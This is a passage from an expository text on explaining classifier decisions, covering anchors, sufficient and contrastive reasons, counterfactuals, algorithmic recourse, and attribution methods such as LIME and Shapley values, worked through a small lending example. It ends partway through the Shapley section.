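Another reply to the criticism is to accept a reason that holds for most cases instead of all. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues popularized this idea in 2018 with anchors. An anchor is an if-then rule for which cases that meet the conditions nearly always get the same class as the observation. Its precision is the share of cases meeting its conditions that get that class, and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet them. The method estimates precision by running the classifier on sampled cases, and it looks for a rule with high coverage among those that reach a chosen precision.

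If all eight rows of the lender's table are equally common, some possible rules for A's rejection compare as follows:

| Fixed values | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| D = 0 and G = 0 | 100% | 25% |
| D = 0 | 75% | 50% |
| G = 0 | 75% | 50% |
| I = 1 and D = 0 | 50% | 25% |
| none | 62.5% | 100% |

The sufficient reason has a precision of 100%. If 70% were enough, "high debt" could be the whole reason, and it would cover twice as many applicants. At 60%, no reason would be needed, because the classifier rejects more than 60% of the rows.

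These figures depend on the population. If half of all applicants have a sufficient income, only 5% have a guarantor, and income, guarantor and debt are independent of one another, the precision of "high debt" rises to 97.5%, which would satisfy a user who demanded 95%. It fails only for the one in 40 high-debt applicants who has both a sufficient income and a guarantor. But A already has the income, so this exception is what A would most want to know about.

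### When no sufficient reason exists

With a fixed list of variables, there is always at least one sufficient reason, because the whole observation guarantees its own class. Texts and molecules vary in size, and they may have no sufficient reason if an explanation is a piece of the input that must guarantee the class of every larger input containing it. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a review that consists of the word "great". The review is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the whole review does not guarantee its class.

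Weinbauer and colleagues proved that sufficient reasons exist for all observations exactly when no observation is part of another with a different class. They found such pairs in nine of the ten data sets they checked, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and film or product sentiment. In one of the nine, which labels molecules by whether they cause mutations, 14% of the molecules are part of another with the opposite label. If a classifier reproduces the labels in any of these nine data sets, no explanation method can give a sufficient reason for every observation.

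Replacing the guarantee with a probability does not always help, because for some observations the probability cannot come close to 1. Many evaluations use a weaker test, which checks only whether a piece of the input keeps the same class when the rest is deleted. Some piece always passes, but Weinbauer and colleagues found tasks in which the result contains no information about the classifier.

*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) applies sufficient reasons to records of events with a fixed number of time steps. One of its rules requires a delivery robot to charge immediately after its battery runs low. If the battery is low at the last step, the robot has no later step in which to charge, so the low battery at that step is a sufficient reason for the violation.

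### What a guarantee costs

The procedure makes only one check per variable, but each check can take a long time, because any combination of the free variables' values might be a counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud note that the check is co-NP-complete in general, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The running time in practice depends on the type of classifier.

For a decision tree, a program can quickly visit every endpoint that the fixed values still allow and check whether they all have the same class. It can also find a sufficient reason quickly, but finding the shortest one is harder. For B, the procedure may stop at {D = 0, G = 0}, from which it can remove nothing, although {I = 0} is shorter. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls a reason from which no value can be removed "subset-minimal" and one of the smallest possible size "cardinally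 minimal". Bassan and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that finding a cardinally minimal reason is NP-hard even for trees, so no fast method exists unless P = NP, which few experts expect.

A shortest sufficient reason is much easier to find for a linear model, because each variable changes the score separately. Suppose an applicant's score is 5 points above the threshold, and four variables could lower it by at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 points if they were free to take any value. Freeing the first two can lower the score by at most 3 points, so the class stays the same, but freeing any three could lower it by at least 6 and change the class. The values of the other two variables are therefore a shortest sufficient reason, which can be found by sorting the possible drops and adding them up from the smallest.

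Classifiers are also easy to check when raising an input can only move the output in one direction, as with the lender's classifier. To test whether some values guarantee a rejection, we can set all the free variables to 1. If the classifier still rejects the applicant, it will reject them whatever values those variables take.

For neural networks, finding a shortest reason belongs to an even harder class of problems than it does for trees. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) conclude that logic-based reasons are unsuitable for image classifiers, because computing them effectively requires a linear or one-directional model. That claim is too strong in general, since trees need be neither linear nor one-directional, but it fairly describes the difficulty with large networks.

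Relaxing the guarantee to a probability makes the computation harder still. The one-pass procedure relies on the fact that fixing more values never weakens a guarantee, but fixing more values can lower precision. In the table above, "high debt" has a precision of 75%, but adding A's sufficient income lowers it to 50%. With a target of 70%, a pass that tries to free debt first, then the guarantor, then income will leave both debt and the guarantor fixed, although fixing either alone would meet the target.

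A second pass would repair this case, but Bassan and colleagues show that even repeated removal can stop too early when explaining a single observation. Finding a subset-minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees. They treat many types of explanation as the same task of finding a small set of variables whose value on some measure reaches a target. The task gets easier when the probability is averaged over all observations, because adding variables can then never lower it.

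### How large a network can provers handle?

A neural-network prover is a program that tries to prove that the class a network assigns stays the same over a region of inputs, or to find a counterexample. For numeric inputs, the user also has to decide how far the free variables may move. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. Work on images usually allows only small changes to each pixel, so the resulting reasons do not hold for arbitrary images.

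De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested a network with 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 activations, the units that make proofs hard. Computing a standard reason took an average of about 4 hours per image for handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness scale, and about 7 hours for small colour photographs. Each average is based on only three images.

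The reasons for the digit classifications contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, far too many to be useful. The prover had not shown that any of those pixels was necessary. It had run out of time on every one, and the standard method keeps a pixel fixed when that happens.

De Palma and colleagues therefore separate the pixels for which the prover found a counterexample from those it could not settle, and let the unsettled ones vary in later checks. This cut the time per digit to about 74 minutes. The reasons were slightly larger, at 457 pixels, but the prover had now found counterexamples for 207 of them, and a user can concentrate on those.

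Boumazouza and colleagues save time by freeing many variables at once. Their program computes an upper limit on how much each variable could reduce the class's lead over the others, then frees a whole group if the sum of its limits is too small to eliminate that lead. On one network for traffic signs, this produced reasons with 322 variables in about 7 seconds, while an earlier method, VeriX+, produced reasons with 338 variables in 185 seconds. On another network it was also faster, but its reasons were longer. Because the limits are cautious, some variables may remain fixed unnecessarily, and this gets worse in deeper networks.

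Kelly and Chockler look for a smallest set of pixels that keeps the class when a mask covers the rest of the image. This requires only running the classifier, with no proofs. Finding this set and several related ones takes about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50, a widely used image network. The pixels are enough to keep the class when the mask covers the rest, but may not be when the rest of the image is different. In one photograph of a ladybug, a small set of pixels was enough for the class "ladybug", but uncovering a few more pixels changed the class to "eft", a young newt.

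### Asking for a particular kind of reason

A user may want the shortest possible reason for a classification, or want to know whether any reason leaves out income. Researchers have usually written a separate program for each such request. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) instead propose a query language, similar to those used for databases. The user describes the explanation they want, and a general program finds it.

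Queries refer to partial observations, in which some values are missing. For example, (?, 0, 0) is B with the income missing. The language can test whether every way of filling in the missing values gives the same class, and whether one partial observation is contained in another. These tests are enough to define a sufficient reason. An earlier language, FOIL, could also define one, but Arenas and colleagues proved that FOIL cannot express "a shortest sufficient reason", even for decision trees. They added a way to compare how many values two partial observations contain. A query can then accept {I = 0} for B and reject {D = 0, G = 0} because it is longer.

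Queries in the language can also test whether a variable is relevant, meaning that it appears in at least one sufficient reason, or necessary, meaning that it appears in all of them. Debt and the guarantor are necessary for A's rejection, and income is irrelevant. For B, all three variables are relevant but none is necessary. Other queries deal with contrastive explanations, the smallest sets of variables whose values can be changed to change the class. Each contrastive explanation shares at least one variable with every sufficient reason.

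A program can answer any fixed query with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, provided that testing all ways of filling in the missing input values is fast, as it is for decision trees and some logical circuits. A SAT solver is a standard tool that searches for values that make a logical formula true. For neural networks that test is the slow part, and a convenient query language does not make it faster.

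A different problem arises when the observation itself has missing values, for instance because an applicant has not yet stated any debts. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes another query system, argues that sufficient reasons do not extend easily to such cases. If I = 1, G = 0 and the debt is unknown, the lender's classifier may approve or reject the application, so there is not yet a class to explain.

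## Why was it not assigned to another class, and what would have changed that?

A sufficient reason explains why an observation was put in its class, but it doesn't mention any other class, and people who ask "why?" often have one in mind. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this point in 1980 with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which *Explanation's Many Contrasts* discusses. The person asking might mean "rather than throwing it away" or some other alternative, and we can't choose an answer until we know which.

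The philosopher Peter Lipton used a famine in India as an example. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than another. It does not explain why the famine struck India rather than a neighbour with the same drought, but a lack of food reserves might. On Lipton's account, an answer to "why this rather than that?" must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of what did not happen.

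Philosophers still disagree about whether all explanations are contrastive, but everyday ones often seem to be. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) cites Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences for the claim that people often prefer explanations that compare what happened with something that could have happened instead, even when they have not asked for a comparison.

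### Which other class?

An example with three classes shows how much the answer depends on the alternative. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
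| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, the classifier returns "cinema". It rules out the beach because the day isn't hot, and the mountain because the friend doesn't like skiing. Each rejected class needs its own reason, since a hot day would not lead to the mountain and a love of skiing would not lead to the beach.

Geibinger and colleagues turn such questions into a search problem. Their program looks for a reason for the actual class, a reason for the alternative, and the conditions that the two reasons share, and it keeps the total as short as possible. They tried it on a small decision tree for irises. The tree requires petals longer than 2.45 cm for both *versicolor* and *virginica*. That length therefore helps to explain why a flower is *versicolor* rather than *setosa*, but not why it is *versicolor* rather than *virginica*.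 For one *versicolor* flower, the difference from *virginica* was that its petals were at most 1.65 cm wide. (The paper's discussion of this flower mentions petal length instead, but the formulas in its results give the width.)

They also found that the shortest pair of reasons may not match the smallest change. In one of their examples, a classifier labels any bird with a pouch under its beak a pelican. It labels a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. A large bird with a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing is therefore a pelican. It would be a seagull if it were small and had no pouch. But the shortest reasons are "it has a pouch" for the pelican and "no pouch, small, grey wing" for the seagull, and this bird could be a seagull without a grey wing. Someone who wants to know what to change should ask for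 the smallest change.

### The smallest sets that can change the class

The notation used for sufficient reasons also gives an exact definition of a contrastive explanation. A set S of variables can change the class while all others stay fixed if

f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x) for at least one possible z,

and it is a contrastive explanation if no smaller set inside it can do the same.

Applicant A's values are (I, D, G) = (1, 0, 0). Changing only the debt gives (1, 1, 0), which the classifier approves, and changing only the guarantor gives (1, 0, 1), which it also approves. Changing only the income gives (0, 0, 0), which it still rejects. A's contrastive explanations are therefore {D} and {G}.

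Applicant B, with (0, 0, 0), needs more than one change to be approved. Changing debt and guarantor does not lead to an approval, because the classifier rejects (0, 1, 1). Changing income and debt does, and so does changing income and guarantor, so B's contrastive explanations are {I, D} and {I, G}. B would have learned from either one that a better-paid job alone is not enough.

These sets also follow from B's two sufficient reasons, {I = 0} and {D = 0, G = 0}. The decision stays the same as long as either reason holds, so B must change I to remove the first and D or G to remove the second. The sets are therefore {I, D} and {I, G}.

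The same holds for every classifier. A set "hits" a collection of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them, and it is a minimal hitting set if it would stop doing so after losing any member. The duality theorem has two halves:

- The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.
- The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations.

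If a set of variables includes none of those in some sufficient reason, changing the set leaves that reason in place, so the class cannot change. Conversely, if changing the set can never change the class, the values of the remaining variables guarantee the class, so they contain a sufficient reason that involves no variable in the set. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this link for classifiers, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces it to an older result about diagnosing faulty systems.

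The theorem lets a program that has found all explanations of one kind derive all those of the other. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a quicker way to find the contrastive ones for decision trees with yes/no inputs. For each endpoint with the other class, the program lists which of the observation's values conflict with the path leading there. It then keeps only the smallest sets. This is fast because a tree has no more such sets than endpoints, whereas an observation can have exponentially many sufficient reasons.

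Contrastive explanations also provide a test for discrimination. Lorini (2022), in *Non-Classical Logics for Explanations in AI Systems*, describes a lender that approves applicants who either have a permanent job or earn over €3,000 a month and are EU citizens. It rejects an applicant who earns over €3,000 a month but has neither a permanent job nor EU citizenship. Citizenship alone is a contrastive explanation of that rejection. Lorini calls a decision biased exactly when at least one of its contrastive explanations consists only of protected variables. Citizenship is a protected variable in this example, so the rejection is biased.

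### The closest case with another outcome

A contrastive explanation names the variables to change but not their new values. This is enough for yes/no variables, which have only one other value. But on the freezing day with the friend who likes reading, {activity} is a contrastive explanation even though switching to skiing changes the class and switching to climbing doesn't. A counterfactual also gives the new values. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have been offered the loan with an income of £45,000.

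Wachter and colleagues look for the altered observation x′ that is closest to the original x and gets the desired output y′. They solve

min over x′, max over λ of: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large when the output for x′ is far from the desired output y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. In practice, a program finds the best x′ for a given λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′, without changing the classifier. The search can get stuck at an x′ that is better only than those near it, so the program starts from several random points. Wachter and colleagues suggest showing people several counterfactuals, because the closest one may not be the most useful.

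The answer depends heavily on d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance-test score and their race. They then asked what would have to be different for a student to get an average prediction. The network returns a grade rather than a class, but the method is the same. For two of the students, three distances gave these answers:

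| Distance | White student with grade average 2.7 and test score 18.3 | Black student with grade average 3.3 and test score 28.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | average 8.4, test 20.6 | average 5.3, test 28.9, white |
| Squared differences, scaled by each variable's spread | average 2.9, test 34.1 | average 3.4, test 33.4, white |
| Absolute differences, scaled by each variable's spread | average 2.7, test 34.9 | average 3.3, test 33.5, white |

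The first distance counts a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in test score, although grade averages vary much less, and it produces impossible averages. Scaling fixes this. The third distance, which Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice, divides each absolute difference by the variable's median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). Using it tends to change few variables, and here the grade average stays the same.

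Even for the lender, someone has to choose a distance. If every change counts the same, A has two equally close counterfactuals, low debt and a guarantor. If reducing the debt counts as three times as large a change as finding a guarantor, the guarantor is the only closest one. A distance is in effect an assumption about which changes are small, and the classifier contains no information about that.

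In the last column of the table, the counterfactuals found with all three distances change the student's race. They can help someone contest the prediction by showing that the network's output depends on race, but they are useless as advice because a student can't change their race.

### What a counterfactual guarantees

Researchers have proposed many properties that counterfactuals ought to have. Amgoud and Cooper ask which of them can go together. They treat any method that answers "why not?" questions as a function from a classifier and an observation to a set of explanations, each of which is a set of values. They then state nine axioms:

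| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every question has at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Observations in the same class have the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the observation has. |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values that every member of the class has. |
| Sceptical Validity | Changing all the values in the explanation, and no others, always changes the class. |
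| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the observation lacks. |
| Strong Validity | Every possible observation with the explanation's values is in another class. |
| Weak Validity | Putting the explanation's values into the observation changes its class. |

No method can satisfy all nine. Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations are impossible, and Success is part of every one. A method that always returns an answer must therefore violate at least one axiom in each of these groups:

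- Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

Some of these conflicts are obvious. An explanation that contains only values the observation has, and also only values it lacks, must be empty. The conflict between Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity is less obvious, but the example of the freezing day with the friend who likes reading shows it. If the temperature changes, the day might be mild, and the classifier still returns "cinema". If the activity changes, it might be climbing, with the same result. If both change, the day might be mild and the activity skiing, which is "cinema" again. No part of this observation guarantees a different class when it changes, so a method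 that requires this guarantee has nothing to return.

The axioms separate five types of counterfactual. The table shows them for two observations, listing only reasons that consist of a single value:

| Type | What it consists of | Mild, climbing (mountain) | Freezing, reading (cinema) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values that every member of the class has | none | none |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Values of the observation for which any change of all of them changes the class, if the rest stay fixed | mild; climbing | none |
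| Global sufficient reason | Values that no member of the class has together | hot; reading | hot |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same, but only values that the observation lacks | hot; reading | hot |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Values that the observation lacks and that would change its class | hot; freezing; reading; skiing | hot; skiing |

Only "beach" has a global necessary reason, that the day is hot. The global and sceptical sufficient reasons in the table are the same, but longer ones differ. For example, "freezing and skiing" always rules out the cinema, but it is not a sceptical reason for the freezing day because that day already has one of the two values, freezing.

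Amgoud and Cooper use "sufficient reason" for values that would lead to a different class, whereas most of the literature uses it for values that guarantee the class the observation got. In Amgoud and Cooper's sense, low debt is a (credulous) sufficient reason *against* A's rejection.

They find that almost all existing methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues, return credulous sufficient reasons, the type with the weakest guarantee. "If your friend had liked skiing, you would have gone to the mountain" is true on the freezing day, but if the weather also turned mild, the classifier would return "cinema". Likewise, low debt is enough for A only while A's income stays sufficient.

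Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. They base this on earlier psychological research and ran no experiment with users. Some observations also have no necessary reason, which is a serious drawback because the people concerned still want to know what could have been different.

### From a counterfactual to advice

Researchers call advice on how to get a better decision "algorithmic recourse". The simplest approach is to give the person a counterfactual, but even a correct counterfactual can fail as advice in several ways.

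People cannot choose to change their age or race, so a method for giving advice has to exclude such variables from the search. There may then be no counterfactual left. For example, if B could not raise their income, no other change would get B approved.

A counterfactual also holds the other inputs fixed, but actions often have side effects. Suppose A pays off the debt by selling a flat whose rent had made A's income sufficient. A's values become (0, 1, 0), and the classifier rejects A again. Side effects can also help. If B finds a better-paid job and uses the salary to pay off the debt, one action changes both variables and gets B approved.

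Wachter and colleagues chose not to use a causal model. They argue that an accurate one is hard to build and to explain to lay people, and that counterfactuals are useful without one, for instance for finding mistakes in one's data. They seem right about mistakes. If the lender has recorded A's debt wrongly, correcting the entry changes only that input. But a counterfactual without a causal model doesn't help A predict what selling the flat would do.

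Karimi (2026) goes much further in *Position*, arguing that explaining AI systems always requires a causal model. The paper offers proofs that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for accurate answers to six kinds of question, including why a decision would have been different. But it defines an accurate answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, which assumes much of the conclusion. We can find out what the lender's classifier returns for (1, 1, 0) just by running it, though we need causal knowledge to find out whether an action would produce those values.

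König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compare three ways of choosing advice:

- A counterfactual explanation is the cheapest change to the inputs that the classifier accepts.
- Causal recourse is the cheapest action that, with its side effects, will probably lead the classifier to accept the person.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse is the cheapest action that will probably make the person qualified.

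Their example is a company that uses a classifier to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. In past data, good candidates often had a master's degree or were very active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A degree makes people better programmers, whereas GitHub activity is mostly a result of already being a good programmer, and anyone can fake it with a tool that posts automatically every day. The first two methods may recommend more GitHub activity because it takes little effort and improves the person's chance of being selected by the classifier. The third would not, because more activity doesn't make the person a better programmer.

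### When the advice stops working

Following advice can take months, and by then the company may have retrained its classifier. König and colleagues show that the advice itself can cause the new classifier to reject people. If many applicants follow the advice by faking their GitHub activity, that activity no longer indicates ability in the new data, so a retrained classifier will stop using it and reject those applicants again.

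In theory, even advice to get a degree can fail in this way. In one of their constructed examples, the classifier accepts people with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom lack a certain independence that also matters for the job. If they all get a degree as advised, only about 18% of them become qualified. Once such people supply a fifth of the training data, the retrained classifier rejects everyone who matches them on degree and GitHub activity, including those who did so from the start.

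König and colleagues prove that improvement-focused advice avoids this problem under certain assumptions about the unobserved causes. They also simulated five artificial settings and one based on college admissions data. In the college setting, retraining cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed the first two kinds of advice by nearly 80%. Retraining did not lower the acceptance rate of people who had followed improvement-focused advice in any setting. The researchers designed the simulations to bring out this contrast by giving each one cause and one effect of the outcome and making the effect easier to change. The size of the drop is therefore no guide to what would happen at a real lender, but the mechanism is plausible wherever people can fake an input.

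Advice can also fail when nobody has faked anything. Many different classifiers may fit the same data about equally well, and chance can determine which one a company uses. *ElliCE* (2026) addresses the problem that a counterfactual for one of these classifiers may not work for another. It approximates the set of all nearly equally good classifiers by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of the model's parameters, and searches for a change that would work for all of them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes several other approaches, such as advice that holds with a chosen probability after a random forest (a large group of decision trees) is retrained.

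Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measures how much more people must change to get this protection. The method takes a list of competing classifiers, which can be of different kinds. In each round, it finds the best change within a size limit under the classifiers' current weights, then gives more weight to those for which that change works least well. On German credit data with 24 linear classifiers and a fixed limit, a change that worked for a single classifier existed in 92.5% of cases on average. For 64.4% of the people, each of the 24 classifiers had some change within the limit that worked for it, but only 57.2% had one change that worked for all 24. With a limit two and a half times as large, Jabbari's method succeeded for 99.7%. Robust advice is therefore usually possible, but following it may require much larger changes.

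Protection against known classifiers may not extend to new ones. On another credit data set, Jabbari's method found changes that worked on all 24 listed classifiers for every person tested, but none of these changes worked on all of 50 new classifiers. *ElliCE* found changes that worked on all 50 for 99% of people. *ElliCE* had an advantage because the new classifiers came from the ellipsoid it is designed to cover. Even so, Jabbari's method did at least as well on four of the six data sets.

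Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object that robust advice can be unfair. To satisfy many classifiers at once, a person has to move to where accepted cases clearly outnumber rejected ones in the data, and such regions mostly reflect how the majority behaves. They tested this on 39 data sets by giving people advice based on one classifier, training replacements on new data, and counting how often the advice still worked. When advice kept working more often, demographic groups also tended to differ more in how much they had to change to follow it. In some cases, making the advice more demanding kept widening these gaps after it had stopped making the advice more likely to work.

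Their proposal is that the company should do some of the work. When it retrains, it can produce several equally good classifiers and use the one that honours the most advice. If a random replacement would accept a particular person with probability p, and the company draws k replacements independently, the chance that at least one accepts the person is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.5 and k = 10 this is 99.9%. But the formula applies to one person, and the company has to use the same classifier for everybody. In the experiments, choosing among 10 replacements did raise the share of advice that still worked, mainly where that share had been neither very low nor very high.

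This would help with accidental differences between classifiers, but not with the GitHub problem. Once applicants have faked their activity, a classifier that rewards it is worse than one that ignores it, so a company has good reason not to choose the first. Ganesh and colleagues also point out that the company's commitment doesn't bind other companies. An applicant who relies on a lender's promise to honour its advice has to go back to that lender, whereas following robust advice improves the applicant's chances with other lenders too.

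## How much did each input variable count in this one output?

Applicant A now knows which values led to the rejection and which changes would reverse it, but many people also want to know how much each variable counted. An attribution gives each input variable a number, which is positive if the variable's value pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Some classifiers already compute these numbers as part of producing the output, so a program only has to display them.

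### Evidence that adds up

Naive Bayes, the type of classifier that Szafron and colleagues explained to molecular biologists, starts with the share of training examples that belong to a class. It multiplies that share by the probability of each observed value within the class. It is "naive" because it treats the variables as independent of one another within each class:

P(class | x) = P(class) × P(x₁ | class) × … × P(xₘ | class) / P(x).

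It is hard to see how much each factor contributes to a long product. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log P(class | x) = log P(class) + log P(x₁ | class) + … + log P(xₘ | class) − log P(x).

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Szafron and colleagues draw one bar per class and divide it into pieces, which they rescale to keep positive. They use base-2 logarithms, so each extra unit of length doubles the odds.

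For their *E. coli* protein, the bar for the winning class, "transport and binding proteins", is about 45 units long. The bar for the runner-up, "cellular processes", is about 43, so the odds are about 2² = 4 to 1. Most of the pieces behind that lead are these:

| Evidence | Winner | Runner-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "potassium transport" | 5.0 | 0 | +5.0 |
| "inner membrane" | 8.1 | 5.4 | +2.7 |
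| "ipr001757" | 4.2 | 5.2 | −1.0 |
| 1,254 variables without a piece of their own | 16.5 | 18.0 | −1.5 |
| Number of training examples in the class | 2.7 | 3.0 | −0.3 |

Two more variables bring the total down to about 2. "Inner membrane" alone multiplies the odds by about 6.5, while "ipr001757" halves them.

Each of these differences compares two classes, so the amount a variable contributed depends on which alternative the user has in mind, even where the evidence adds up exactly. "Inner membrane" favours the winner by 2.7 over the runner-up, by 0.7 over another class and by 8.1 over a third.

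Readers can also easily mistake the length of a piece for a count of examples. The variable "magnesium" adds 7.2 to the bar for energy metabolism and 8.2 to the bar for fatty-acid metabolism, though 13 training proteins of the first class have it and only 7 of the second. The fatty-acid class is much smaller, so 7 proteins are a larger share of it.

In logistic regression, the variables' contributions also add up, on the log-odds scale. Compared with an average case, a variable with weight w contributes w times the difference between its value and its average value.

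The lender's classifier is not additive, so the effect of one input can depend on the others. A guarantor would get A approved but would not help B, whose income is too low. No single number can therefore describe a guarantor's effect for every applicant, and the methods below differ in how they handle this.

### The effect of a very small change

If the score changes smoothly with the inputs, a program can compute its slope in the direction of each variable. The list of slopes is the gradient. Baehrens and colleagues proposed it as an explanation of single classifications:

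η(x) = (∂p/∂x₁, …, ∂p/∂xₘ), evaluated at the observation x,

where p is the probability of the positive class. A positive entry means that a slight increase in that variable would raise the probability, and a larger entry means a stronger effect. The gradient therefore answers the question "which small changes would affect the score most?".

Baehrens and colleagues tried this on a classifier that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. It was trained on 2,000 compounds, each described by how often 142 molecular substructures occur in it. The researchers computed gradients for 4,512 other compounds and ranked the substructures by average slope. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful ranked near the top. The tenth, which was rare in the data, ranked 81st. Five substructures known to reduce harm had an average rank of 138 out of 142.

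The gradients also showed an exception that the averages hide. Epoxides are substructures that usually make a compound more harmful, but their gradients were just below zero in almost all steroids that contained them. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides do not have this harmful effect in steroids.

A gradient can't show how much each variable counted where the score is flat. Baehrens and colleagues describe a class whose members lie between two clusters of the other class. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, so every slope there is zero. The second derivatives still show which variable matters, but not in which direction, because moving either way leads to the other class. If the score is constant over a whole region, the second derivatives are zero too.

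The lender's classifier is flat everywhere except where it jumps from rejection to approval, and its inputs have no values between 0 and 1. For classifiers without a smooth score, Baehrens and colleagues fit a smooth classifier that approximates the original and take the gradient of the approximation. In a test with handwritten twos and eights, the approximation gave a different class from the original on 2% of the test images. But two classifiers that assign the same class to nearly every observation can still have different gradients, so the approximation's gradient may not describe the original.

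### A straight-line fit around one case

LIME, which one of IBM's designers had tried on trousers, looks at larger changes and needs no smooth score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Divide the observation into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing random parts.
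3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model g to the recorded scores, using only a few of the parts.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is the distance between the copy z and the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The weights of g are the explanation. For a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu, they might show sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The question LIME answers is "which simple sum best imitates the classifier around this case?".

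The choice of σ can reverse the ranking of the variables. The lender has only eight possible applicants, so we can fit the linear model to all of them instead of sampling. If an applicant's weight is divided by four for each input that differs from A's, the best linear fit adds 0.36 to the score for a sufficient income and 0.64 each for low debt and a guarantor. If all eight applicants have the same weight, it adds 0.75 for income and 0.25 for each of the others. Income is the least important variable in the first fit and the most important in the second. Both fits are correct for their own neighbourhoods, and someone has to choose the neighbourhood's size, just as someone has to choose the distance for counterfactuals.

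Ribeiro and colleagues name two other limits. The parts may be unsuitable. For example, no set of image patches can explain a classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". The classifier may also be so irregular around the observation that no linear model imitates it well. A program can detect the second problem by measuring how far g's outputs are from the recorded scores, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users that measurement.

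### Sharing out the difference from the average

Another approach is to hide a variable's value and see how the output changes. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) compares two methods that do this. The first, EXPLAIN, hides one variable at a time. It replaces the variable's value with each possible value, averages the resulting outputs, weighted by how common each value is, and subtracts that average from the original output.

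Hiding A's income changes nothing, because the classifier rejects A either way. If both values of every input are equally common, hiding either the debt or the guarantor raises the average output to 1/2, so each of those values gets −1/2. No single change would get B approved, so hiding any one value has no effect and all three variables get 0. B therefore learns nothing about the rejection from these scores.

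IME, the second method, hides every possible set of variables and gives each variable its Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Here the participants are the input variables, and the proceeds are the difference between this output and the average output.

Let v(S) be the average output when the variables in S keep the observation's values and all others vary. With all eight of the lender's rows equally likely, and 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the averages are:

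| Values that stay fixed | v(S) for A (1, 0, 0) | v(S) for B (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| I | 3/4 | 0 |
| D | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| G | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| I and D | 1/2 | 0 |
| I and G | 1/2 | 0 |
| D and G | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

To find a variable's Shapley value, we reveal the observation's values one after another, note how much the average changes when we reveal that variable, and repeat this for every order. The Shapley value is the mean of these changes. For A's income, the six orders give:

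- +3/8 in the two orders that start with income (from 3/8 to 3/4)
- +1/4 in the two orders where income comes second (from 1/4 to 1/2)
- 0 in the two orders where income comes last (from 0 to 0).

The mean is 5/24. The general formula for d variables gives each set the weight that corresponds to its share of the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i.

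The results for the two applicants are:

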